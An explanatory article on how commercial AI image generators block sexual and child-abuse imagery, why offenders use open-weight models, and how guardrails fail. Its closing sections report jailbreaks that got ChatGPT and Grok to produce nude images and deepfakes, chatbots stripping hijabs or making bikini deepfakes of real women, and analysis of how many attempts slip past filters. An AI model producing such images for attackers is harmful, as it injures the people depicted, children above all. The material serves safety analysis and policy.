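# Guardrails against explicit images in commercial AI, and why offenders turn to open-weight models

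## What do these guardrails prevent, and what is an open-weight model?

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description or changes a picture that the user supplies. Several large companies offer one as an online service, and most of these services refuse at least some sexual requests. A guardrail is any measure that stops such a service from producing or showing forbidden content. Other image generators come as files that anyone can download and run at home, and whoever runs them can switch off most of their guardrails. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), modified copies of these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

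### Three kinds of sexual imagery

A filter for explicit pictures often has to deal with three kinds of content that share little except nudity.

Lawful adult imagery shows either real adults who agreed to it or invented adults, who cannot be harmed by being depicted. Critics object that models trained on existing pornography repeat its stereotypes, and that the people in the training pictures never consented. These complaints are serious, but they concern how developers build the models and how the pictures affect culture.

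Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. The AI-made form is usually called a "deepfake". *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such pictures on the social network X, classes them as a form of image-based sexual abuse, alongside the sharing of real nude photographs. Earlier research summarised in the study found that victims of this abuse suffered social rupture, isolation and a sense of threat to their whole existence, well beyond the initial distress. The victims are mostly women and girls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The true share could well be higher, since people can only report fakes they know about.

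A fake image mostly keeps its power to harm even when everyone knows it is fake, because it still shows the victim's face and still circulates among people who know her. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image even when the material is entirely synthetic. A "made with AI" label corrects the false belief that the image is real, but that belief is only part of the injury.

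Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any sexually explicit depiction of a child, whether a camera or a program made it. Offenders make some AI-generated CSAM from a photograph of a real child, and some with a model they have trained on pictures of a particular child. That child may be a past victim of abuse, so a survivor can appear in new abuse scenes years after the abuse ended. Offenders also use fabricated pictures for blackmail. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation. In these surveys, 1 in 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and 13 per cent of sexual extortion victims said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material.

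Images of children who do not exist are a harder case. Before today's image generators, some philosophers argued that material made without any real child need not be harmful in itself and might even keep some people from offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this argument for AI-made CSAM, though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

The strongest reason not to regard synthetic CSAM as harmless is that it takes up police time. Investigators who find a realistic picture have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescue, and every synthetic picture takes time from that search. Some image generators were also trained on data linked to real abuse. In 2023 a researcher found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned pictures used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. The evidence that synthetic material leads users towards contact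 with children is weaker. Among users of CSAM in general, heavier use is correlated with more attempts to contact children, but this doesn't show that one causes the other, and some population studies have pointed the other way. Ó Ciardha and colleagues grant that the population data are hard to interpret, and they leave room for research on whether some tightly controlled material, distinct from AI CSAM, might help particular people avoid offending. Their case against the "harmless" view doesn't depend on escalation, because it also rests on the burden on investigators and the use of real children's likenesses.

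One filter may treat such different things alike largely because the differences are not visible in the picture. A classifier, a model that scores text or images for forbidden content, can estimate how much nudity an image contains, but it cannot determine from the pixels whether the woman shown exists or whether she agreed. Age is at least partly visible, though the difference between a young adult and an older teenager often is not. A company can avoid these questions by refusing all nudity, including lawful material, but if it allows lawful adult pictures, it has to answer them for every request.

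### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, programs that turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) explains to non-experts how Stable Diffusion does this.

1. The program splits the user's description, the prompt, into short pieces called tokens.
2. A text encoder turns the tokens into lists of numbers. Its developers trained it on pictures together with their captions, so the numbers for "rabbit" carry information about what rabbits look like.
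3. The program fills a small grid with random numbers. This is the starting noise, and a different draw gives a different picture for the same prompt.
4. A neural network estimates which part of the grid is noise, given the numbers from the prompt, and the program subtracts some of it. It then repeats the step many times. Early on there is only a vague layout; details come later.
5. A last component enlarges the cleaned grid into a full-size picture.

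Developers train the network in step 4 by adding noise to real pictures and adjusting the network until it estimates the added noise well. Over many pictures, it learns regularities of the whole collection, such as how light falls on a face or how cloth folds. It does not look anything up when it runs, and the finished picture is normally not a copy of a training image, although models do sometimes reproduce one. None of the five steps checks whether the result is acceptable. Any check on the prompt or the finished picture requires separate software around the model.

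Image editing works in the same way but starts from an existing photograph. The user marks a region or describes a change, and the program generates new content to match the surrounding light, skin and pose, while keeping the rest of the photograph. Restorers use this to repair scratches. A nudify tool, an app or site that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, uses it to replace clothes with an invented body. The model doesn't need to have seen the person before, because the photograph supplies the face, so a single holiday picture from a social media page is enough to make someone a victim. The body in the fake image is a guess based on other people's bodies and doesn't reveal what the victim's own body looks like.

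### Combining things never seen together

A model can also draw things that appear in none of its training pictures. For example, it can draw a chair in the form of an avocado if its training data included chairs and avocados separately. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, or concept fusion. The concern for child safety is that a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images.

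Nobody outside law enforcement can lawfully test that directly in the United States, so Kale and colleagues tested harmless stand-ins. They trained small diffusion models on portraits from a public collection of celebrity faces, using only pictures of blond people without glasses and people with glasses who were not blond. Then they had the models generate faces and counted how many showed blond people with glasses.

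When the training data had 4,000 blond portraits and 750 portraits with glasses, about 0.1 per cent of the generated faces had both features. With 1,000 portraits of people in glasses, the rate rose to 1.5 per cent. That is low for any one picture, but a program that made 1,000 pictures would produce about 15 with both features. These rates are also for models that nobody had steered towards the combination. In a second version, with black hair in place of blond, the researchers steered the models towards both features. The combination then appeared in 27 per cent of pictures after training on 250 portraits with glasses, and in 9 per cent after training on 64.

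Experiments with simple shapes give some idea of when models can combine what they have learned, which bears on how far this carries over to a large commercial model. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained models on only some of the eight possible combinations of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, then asked for the others. The models first learned to draw combinations that differed from the nearest training example in one feature, and later those that differed in two. Success on the whole picture depended on the product of the separate skills. If a model gets each of three features right half the time, independently, it gets all three right one time in eight. At 90 per cent each, it gets all three right about 73 per cent of the time. An ability to combine features can therefore seem to arrive suddenly although the separate skills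 improved gradually, so failing to find it in an early version of a model is weak evidence about the next version.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. They used four shapes in eight colours. When the training set covered three quarters of the 32 pairings, the models drew every missing pairing correctly, whereas more pictures of the same pairings brought no consistent gain. The models were far better at recombining familiar features than at extending one beyond its training range. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed from 27 onwards.

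Coloured circles are very different from photographs of people, and both groups of researchers warn against applying their results directly to large models. Still, recombination worked best when the training pictures were varied, and a collection of billions of web pictures shows people of all ages in a wide range of settings. It would be rash to assume that a large model cannot combine two things just because no training picture shows them together.

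### Weights, and the computer they run on

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which encode what the model has learned and determine how it turns input into output. The small models in the blond-hair experiment had 295 million weights, and large image generators can have billions. Anyone with the weights and some fairly standard software can run the model.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. They send a prompt over the internet and get a picture back, while the weights stay on the owner's machines. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

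The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further, generally on a much smaller set of pictures, to change what it can do. An illustrator might fine-tune a model on her own drawings so that it works in her style. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and needs a powerful computer. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For example, if one layer of a network holds a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a million in all, LoRA might add to it the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, so the training has to set only 16,000 new numbers. The resulting file is small and easy to share, but it works only when loaded with the large model it belongs to. These advantages also help an offender who wants a model to reproduce a particular real person's face,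 or to produce explicit scenes that the original model rendered badly.

People often call all such downloadable models "open-source", but not all of them qualify. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source software licences, requires developers to release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and detailed information about the data. The legal terms must also leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share the system. Developers may withhold data that they cannot lawfully share. When volunteers tested existing language models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although anyone could download their weights. Offenders need only the weights, but outsiders who want to prevent abuse cannot easily find out whether a model learned from sexual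 pictures, or from pictures of children, without information about its training data.

A closed model runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can screen each prompt and picture, keep records, close accounts, and change the model for everyone overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can stop offering an open-weight model for download, but existing copies keep working.

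With an open-weight model on a home computer, the user decides which checks run, if any, and no company receives the prompts or the pictures. It is also common for someone to put an open-weight model on a server and sell access through a website or an app. The customer needs neither a powerful computer nor any skill, and the only guardrails are those the operator chooses to install. Many nudify tools are built on open models that their operators have tuned to remove clothes.

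## How does a commercial service refuse explicit requests?

The owner of a closed model can screen every prompt and every picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated September 2026, explains how OpenAI does this for the image generator inside ChatGPT. In a system card, a developer describes a model's safeguards and the tests it ran on them. Outsiders cannot verify much of what the developer reports.

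### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a nude version. OpenAI's usage policies forbid sexual deepfakes of real people, and its services have several safeguards against such requests.

OpenAI put its earliest guardrail in place before it trained the model. It ran classifiers over the training data to remove, or at least reduce, explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) adds that the company reports any confirmed CSAM it finds in training data to the authorities. A model trained on little explicit material should be worse at generating it, but may still combine things it learned separately, so OpenAI also checks users' requests and the images they receive.

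When the request arrives, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy. If the request breaks the policy, ChatGPT refuses, and the image generator never receives it. This step has changed recently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes text classifiers doing the same job. These classifiers learn from labelled examples, so to change a rule, a company may have to collect new examples and retrain them. A language model can work from the written rule, so the company can change the rule by rewriting it.

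OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a language model built to sort text according to a written policy. OpenAI found that, despite this flexibility, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better, and that reasoning through a policy can take a lot of time and computing power. Using a larger model did not reliably improve results. On one set of test messages, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9 per cent, the same as the larger version and three points above gpt-5-thinking, a much more general model. (The score, called F1, falls both when a model misses forbidden text and when it flags harmless text.) On a second set, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher.

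If the request about the colleague gets past the policy check, it reaches what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which examines the photograph and the instruction together. A filter that examined each separately could miss a harmful edit. An instruction to change someone's clothes is routine for a fashion retailer, and a photograph of a teenager at a swimming pool is harmless in a family album, but together they may amount to a request for abuse material.

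The same safety model then inspects the finished picture, and if the picture breaks the rules, the user never sees it. This check can catch nudity that nobody requested, which the generator may add when it fills in details the user left out. It also makes clever wording less useful, because nudity is visible in the picture whatever the user typed. The drawback is that OpenAI has by then used computing power on a picture it throws away.

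OpenAI tested the full system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models tested, answered 10.4 per cent of the sexual prompts with an acceptable picture. The checks blocked 89.1 per cent, and about half a per cent got through, so protection against sexual pictures depends almost entirely on blocking them. For forbidden content in general, 77 per cent of prompts led to an acceptable picture and the checks blocked only 22 per cent. For political prompts, the acceptable share was 90 per cent. The difference is probably because a political or violent request often has a tame version that the generator can draw instead, while an explicit request usually has none.

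Such tests are hardest to run for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where they matter most. OpenAI runs several separate evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors. But developers normally test a safeguard by attacking it, which is called red teaming, and OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that US law bans doing this with CSAM, even if the material is simulated.

### Why check both the words and the picture?

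The April system card has separate figures for each layer. OpenAI generated pictures with ChatGPT Images 2.0 from prompts written to break its rules on all subjects, not only sex. An automated grader then identified the pictures that broke the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements. For each of these pictures, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check would have stopped it and whether the image check would have.

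In standard mode, OpenAI's image generator draws roughly what the user asked for. In "thinking" mode, it reasons about the request first, and OpenAI has trained it to change a forbidden request so that the resulting picture is allowed.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
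| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In standard mode the image check did better than the prompt check, but it missed 87 pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of those, or 69 per cent, compared with 77 per cent overall. A picture that gets past one check is therefore slightly more likely than average to get past the other, but the overlap is small enough that running both is worthwhile.

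When OpenAI counted every prompt, 99.1 per cent ended safely in standard mode and 99.2 per cent in thinking mode, which is practically the same. The checks in thinking mode caught a smaller share of the bad pictures, but that mode produced far fewer of them to begin with. A likely reason for the lower catch rate is that blatant requests are the easiest both for the generator to tone down and for the checks to catch, so mostly subtle ones remain. A filter's catch rate is therefore a poor measure of a service's safety unless one also knows how often the model produces forbidden images.

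### Where the line runs for lawful adult material

All these checks enforce a company's policy, which could allow some sexual material. OpenAI signalled that it was studying how to allow adults more mature conversations with ChatGPT, including erotic ones, provided it could verify their age and keep minors out. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian newspaper, OpenAI postponed the plan, known as "adult mode", several times and then left it without a launch date. On 6 September 2026, the existing restrictions still applied to people who asked ChatGPT for erotic content.

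Checking users' ages would solve only part of the problem for pictures, because it doesn't establish the age or consent of the person shown. Written erotica about invented characters mostly avoids this problem. A company that allowed adult pictures could at least refuse to make sexual edits to uploaded photographs.

Other companies have been more permissive with adults, most notoriously xAI, whose chatbot Grok made sexualised edits of real people's photographs. Published rules on children differ less between companies. OpenAI prohibits any use of its services to sexualise people under 18, including role-play and CSAM, whether or not AI made any part of the material. The ban also applies to developers who build on OpenAI's models, and any tools they aim at minors may not create sexually explicit or suggestive content. Runway makes AI video and image generators, and its *Our Approach to Child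 Safety* likewise prohibits everything that depicts or promotes the sexualisation of children.

### Known images and new ones

Services also have to deal with what users upload. OpenAI has caught some people uploading CSAM to ChatGPT and asking for a detailed description of it, and others uploading it as part of sexual role-play. A service has two main ways to recognise such images, depending on whether they are already known.

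Services use hash matching to detect known pictures. A hash is a short string of digits, calculated from a file, that serves as its fingerprint. Specialists share a list of hashes of pictures they have confirmed to be CSAM. A service compares the hash of every upload with this list, so it never needs to hold the illegal pictures.

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it would miss a copy that someone had resized. Perceptual hashes avoid this by recording roughly what the picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to a greyscale grid nine cells wide and eight high, then records whether each cell is brighter than the one to its right. That gives eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 ones and zeros. A smaller or slightly blurred copy produces nearly the same 64 digits, and the software treats two pictures as a match if only a few digits differ.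 The systems in real use are more elaborate but work on a similar principle.

OpenAI checks uploads against CSAM that its child safety team has flagged and against a library that Thorn has vetted. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* also mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet. Since someone has already verified each listed image, a match is strong evidence that the upload is CSAM.

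Hash matching recognises only pictures that are already in a database, so it can check uploads but is of little use on an image generator's output, almost all of which is new. To detect new material, services need classifiers that estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. Runway, for example, checks uploads with a hash database and a CSAM classifier, and uses other classifiers to detect attempts to create CSAM.

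Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five of these classifiers on the market. Two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, account for the overwhelming majority of the use that platforms have disclosed. There are so few mainly because developers need abuse images to train such a model, and possessing them is illegal. With so few suppliers, a weakness in one product may affect dozens of services. Until recently, outsiders could not look for such weaknesses because no supplier had published detailed test results.

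### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

That changed on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI (2026) released its own CSAM classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, helped train and evaluate the classifier. This partnership let OpenAI use access-controlled data from past cases.

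OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company describes it as the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether the abuse material may be AI-generated. Investigators could use that signal to decide which pictures to look at first, since a real photograph may show a child who needs rescue now. But the signal can presumably be wrong, and investigators might be late to look at a real photograph that it marked as synthetic.

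OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48 per cent fewer images but find about as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. The following counts are illustrative; only the 48 per cent reduction and the roughly equal number of abusive images found come from OpenAI.

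| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 900 | 420 |
| Precision | 10% | about 19% |

Precision, the share of flagged images that really are abusive, nearly doubles here, from 100 in 1,000 to 100 in 520. It would rise by the same ratio from any starting point, for example from 40 per cent to about 77 per cent. The "twice as likely" figure therefore follows from the other two and is not a separate improvement.

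This is still a real gain, because reviewers in the example open 480 fewer harmless pictures to find the same 100 abusive ones. Some of those harmless pictures would be private family photographs, and each false alarm may put an innocent user under suspicion. At OpenAI, trained staff look at material only after a classifier has flagged it, so reducing flags also reduces how many users' pictures they see.

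The comparison doesn't show how much abuse each tool misses. If the uploads in the example contained 150 abusive images, each tool found 100 of them and missed 50. A classifier's recall is the share of abusive images it finds. The operator can usually raise recall by lowering the threshold, the score at which the software flags an image, but the software then flags more harmless pictures too, and precision falls.

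Precision also depends on how common abuse images are. An imaginary classifier might catch 90 per cent of abusive images and wrongly flag one harmless image in a thousand. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it raises 900 correct flags and one false one, so its precision is above 99 per cent. If the same classifier checks a million uploads, of which 100 are abusive, it finds 90 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, and its precision drops to roughly 8 per cent. ROOST, an organisation that makes free online safety software, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI explains in its model card why precision can look so different on real traffic.

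Three companies tried the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video models for other developers, confirmed 72 per cent of its high-confidence flags as previously unidentified CSAM. At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures are not directly comparable. The fal figure is precision for high-confidence flags, and the SafetyKit figure is recall for one kind of image. The invideo figure is only a loose guide to precision, because bans also depend on the company's own rules. More than a quarter of the high-confidence flags at fal were not confirmed as new CSAM, which is a good reason to have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it.

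*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports a troubling racial gap, the most serious of the results. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3 per cent of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the test. It therefore missed nearly 39 per cent of the images tagged as Black and between 10 and 16 per cent of the rest. If the test images resemble real ones, it is two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abuse image of a Black child as one of a child from another group.

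The training data, which OpenAI gets from third parties, may be part of the cause. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a classifier trained on a different collection, such as the British police's Child Abuse Imagery Database, would perform differently. They also object to the categories, because American racial labels describe people's appearance poorly. Nobody can say whether the rival products are fairer, because their makers have not published comparable figures.

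The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Both gaps are serious, but a company that knows about them can send more of the doubtful cases to human reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing its weak results. OpenAI deserves the praise, but they are not entirely independent, because one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which built the classifier into its own software for the launch. OpenAI has called for shared, independent tests of such systems. ROOST has started a study of their accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote two of the papers on AI-made CSAM discussed above.

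### What happens to people who persist

If a refusal is the only consequence, the user loses nothing but time and can try again. Commercial services therefore track these attempts and act against the accounts that make them.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that its child safety team reported every instance of CSAM to NCMEC, including uploads and requests, and immediately banned the account. If there were signs that a child was still being abused, the team investigated further and sent NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling. Some banned users opened new accounts, so a separate investigations team looked for them. Runway has a similar policy of permanently banning the user and, "where appropriate", reporting to NCMEC.

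In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder step for people who use ChatGPT to look for abuse material. According to Newsroom America, a warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the person to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, during which specialist support stays available. Further violations can lead to longer suspensions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

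There is a case for warning some people before banning them. A ban removes a person from one service, but he may well keep looking elsewhere. A warning reaches him while he is looking, perhaps before he has found anything, and can give him the number of someone to talk to. But a determined offender also learns from it that the company is watching. OpenAI took advice on the design from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan, researchers who had independently evaluated a trial of such messages.

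Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, where enforcement is less direct. When OpenAI sees someone trying to make or upload CSAM through an app, it notifies the app's developer, who can then ban the user. If the problem persists and the developer fails to deal with it, OpenAI bans the developer. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to plan for abuse as early as possible, especially if their product handles uploads, messages or image editing, because safeguards are harder to add to a finished product.

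OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs it. Offenders often use one service to contact a child and another to store or make pictures, so each company may hold only part of the evidence.

Reports of CSAM go to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes them on to the police. Before a report goes out, somebody has to look at the flagged picture, decide whether it is illegal and record the decision. Large companies employ teams for this, but a small developer often has nobody, so OpenAI gives its classifier only to organisations that can review what it flags and report it to NCMEC. ROOST's free software, Coop, handles both review and reporting.

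Report counts need careful reading for the same reason. A small group of companies sends the vast majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If more companies start using classifiers, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same, and a service that reports nothing may not be checking for abuse.

The material police then receive can include very long chat records. OpenAI is offering child protection units software that helps investigators go through these records, spot possible connections and put events in order. The software links each finding to its source.

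Besides refusing requests, a commercial service can expose an offender to the authorities. Even a failed attempt can leave a record connected to his account, and the company may hand that record over. He would face this risk even if the filters let most of his requests through.

### Labels that trace a picture

ChatGPT Images 2.5 also marks the pictures it makes. It adds C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record in the image file that shows where the picture came from. This metadata can be lost when someone uploads the picture or takes a screenshot, so OpenAI also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that software can detect in the picture itself.

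These labels help trace a picture but do nothing to prevent it. If a fake nude of the colleague got past every check and turned up in an office group chat, an investigator could learn from a label that OpenAI's system had generated it and ask the company for records, but people in the office could still look at it. A missing label proves very little, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home decides whether to add one.

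## How do commercial guardrails fail?

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 included prompts that the company had written to elicit sexual pictures. With one of the two models tested, 0.52 per cent of these prompts produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user, compared with 2.07 per cent for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0. This fourfold difference may be a difference of only three pictures.

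### One picture against four

OpenAI doesn't state how many sexual prompts it used. The smallest number that fits all its percentages is 193, which would give these counts:

| | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 20 (10.4%) | 169 (87.6%) | 4 (2.07%) |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, Flare model | 28 (14.5%) | 163 (84.5%) | 2 (1.04%) |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, Sunburst model | 20 (10.4%) | 172 (89.1%) | 1 (0.52%) |

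A multiple of 193 would fit as well, so the counts are inferred. If they are right, the difference between the old version and Sunburst could easily be luck. OpenAI ran the same prompts on each version, so the comparison depends on the prompts where the results differed. If Sunburst's one failure was also among the old version's four, Sunburst did better on three prompts and worse on none. Otherwise it did better on four and worse on one. If the two versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either version. Three differences would then all favour the same version 25 per cent of the time, and five would split at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are well above the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is 5 per cent. OpenAI reports no significant change in the share of forbidden pictures shown, for sex or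 any other category.

One failure in 193 is also too little data to estimate Sunburst's own failure rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 per cent to almost 3 per cent. An automated grader labelled the results, and if it had marked one more picture as forbidden, the rate would have doubled. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so 0.52 per cent is not the failure rate for ordinary requests. These figures are from September, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

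### Relying on the checks

The other columns, which are based on larger counts, confirm that protection against sexual pictures depends heavily on blocking. Among the sexual prompts that did not end in an acceptable picture, the checks missed about one in 170, compared with about one in 21 across all subjects.

This arrangement increases the effect of any weakness in the checks. If a trick got 5 per cent of the blocked prompts past the checks, whatever their subject, about 4.5 per cent of the sexual prompts would produce a forbidden picture, compared with about 1.1 per cent of the whole test set, where most prompts ended in an acceptable picture. These are upper limits, because they assume that every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced something forbidden. Some prompts were blocked before they reached the generator, and OpenAI doesn't count them separately from those whose pictures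 were blocked after being generated.

OpenAI probably has to rely on checks here, since explicit requests seldom have a tame version. Checks also have the advantage that a company can revise them within days without retraining the generator.

### Many attempts at a small chance

A guardrail failure rate of half a per cent would be excellent if each person tried once. If each attempt has a chance *r* of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of *n* attempts gets through is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

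| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, *r* = 0.52% | Chance of at least one success, *r* = 2.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| 10 | 5% | 19% |
| 100 | 41% | 88% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

Someone needs 34 attempts for an even chance of success at the higher rate and 133 at the lower rate. Cutting the failure rate to a quarter makes a persistent user work about four times as long, which is useful but won't stop someone willing to spend an evening trying.

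A service therefore also needs to act against accounts. Blocked requests outnumber successful ones by 172 to one on Sunburst's inferred counts, so a persistent user is normally blocked many times before he gets anything. If the service closed his account at the fifth block, his chance of getting a forbidden picture first would be about 3 per cent. He would need about 24 accounts for a 50 per cent chance, and each one would give the company more evidence against him.

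Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate a person's chance of success. If one of the 193 prompts always worked and the other 192 never did, the average success rate would still be 0.52 per cent, but a person who sent one of the 192 a hundred times would get nothing, while a person who knew the working prompt would succeed every time. Actual systems lie somewhere between this extreme and pure chance. Repeating a request that a filter has classified correctly will usually bring the same refusal, so the formula overestimates the chance of success for people who do this. It underestimates the chance for people who learn from each refusal or get a working prompt from somebody else. A company that discovers such a prompt has to fix the weakness for everyone as well as ban the user who found it.

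### Why the checks miss things

Some guardrails fail because it is unclear whether a rule applies. Most people would say that a service should refuse to undress a stranger, but it is less clear what counts as undressing. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by the Guardian in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI removed headscarves from simulated portraits of women, though they refused some requests to remove a dress. The chatbots often treated the headscarf as styling. For a woman who never shows her hair in public, such a picture may be a serious violation, but a nudity classifier wouldn't flag it. The same edit is harmless if she makes it herself to try out a haircut.

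Swimwear raises a similar problem. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a WIRED investigation that found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. Bikini pictures are ordinary in holiday albums and shop catalogues, so a nudity check would be right to pass them. The company therefore needs a separate rule about altering photographs of real people, and some way to tell who has agreed.

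Even with a clear rule, a classifier has to turn a range of pictures into a yes or a no. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that app developers can use to screen text and images. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harmful content, and developers can set their own thresholds for the scores. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether a sexual score of 50 per cent meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. It could mean either, because such a score generally reflects how sure the classifier is, not how explicit the picture is.

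If a classifier scores an acceptable image higher than a prohibited one, no threshold will allow the first and block the second. Suppose an anatomy drawing scores 0.6 and a fake nude scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.55 blocks the drawing and allows the fake. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 blocks both, and raising it to 0.65 allows both.

Checks can also fail because each one covers only part of the evidence, as when a filter checks an instruction without the photograph it applies to. CSAM detection can have the same weakness. According to Tech Policy Press, some classifiers are trained on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a separate model that estimates age. Developers can build the combined kind without handling illegal images, but it misses abuse that doesn't show the signals its two parts detect. A classifier trained on real cases can recognise a wider range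 of signs.

The hardest problem is that users adapt, while a test set like OpenAI's stays the same. In June 2026 Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, got ChatGPT to produce nude images of invented adults, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of a BBC report. OpenAI added safeguards against the prompt. Mindgard's earlier research had shown that ChatGPT could produce nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but Mindgard said another approach still worked and showed the BBC a new picture made that way. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Axios' own attempts were refused, but Mindgard said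 repeated attempts could succeed.

These findings predate ChatGPT Images 2.5, so the same approaches may no longer work. But they show why a low score on a fixed set of prompts is limited reassurance, since an attacker can write a prompt that isn't in the set. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, called the contest a "cat-and-mouse game" in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, and pointed to AI's poor grasp of intent and context.

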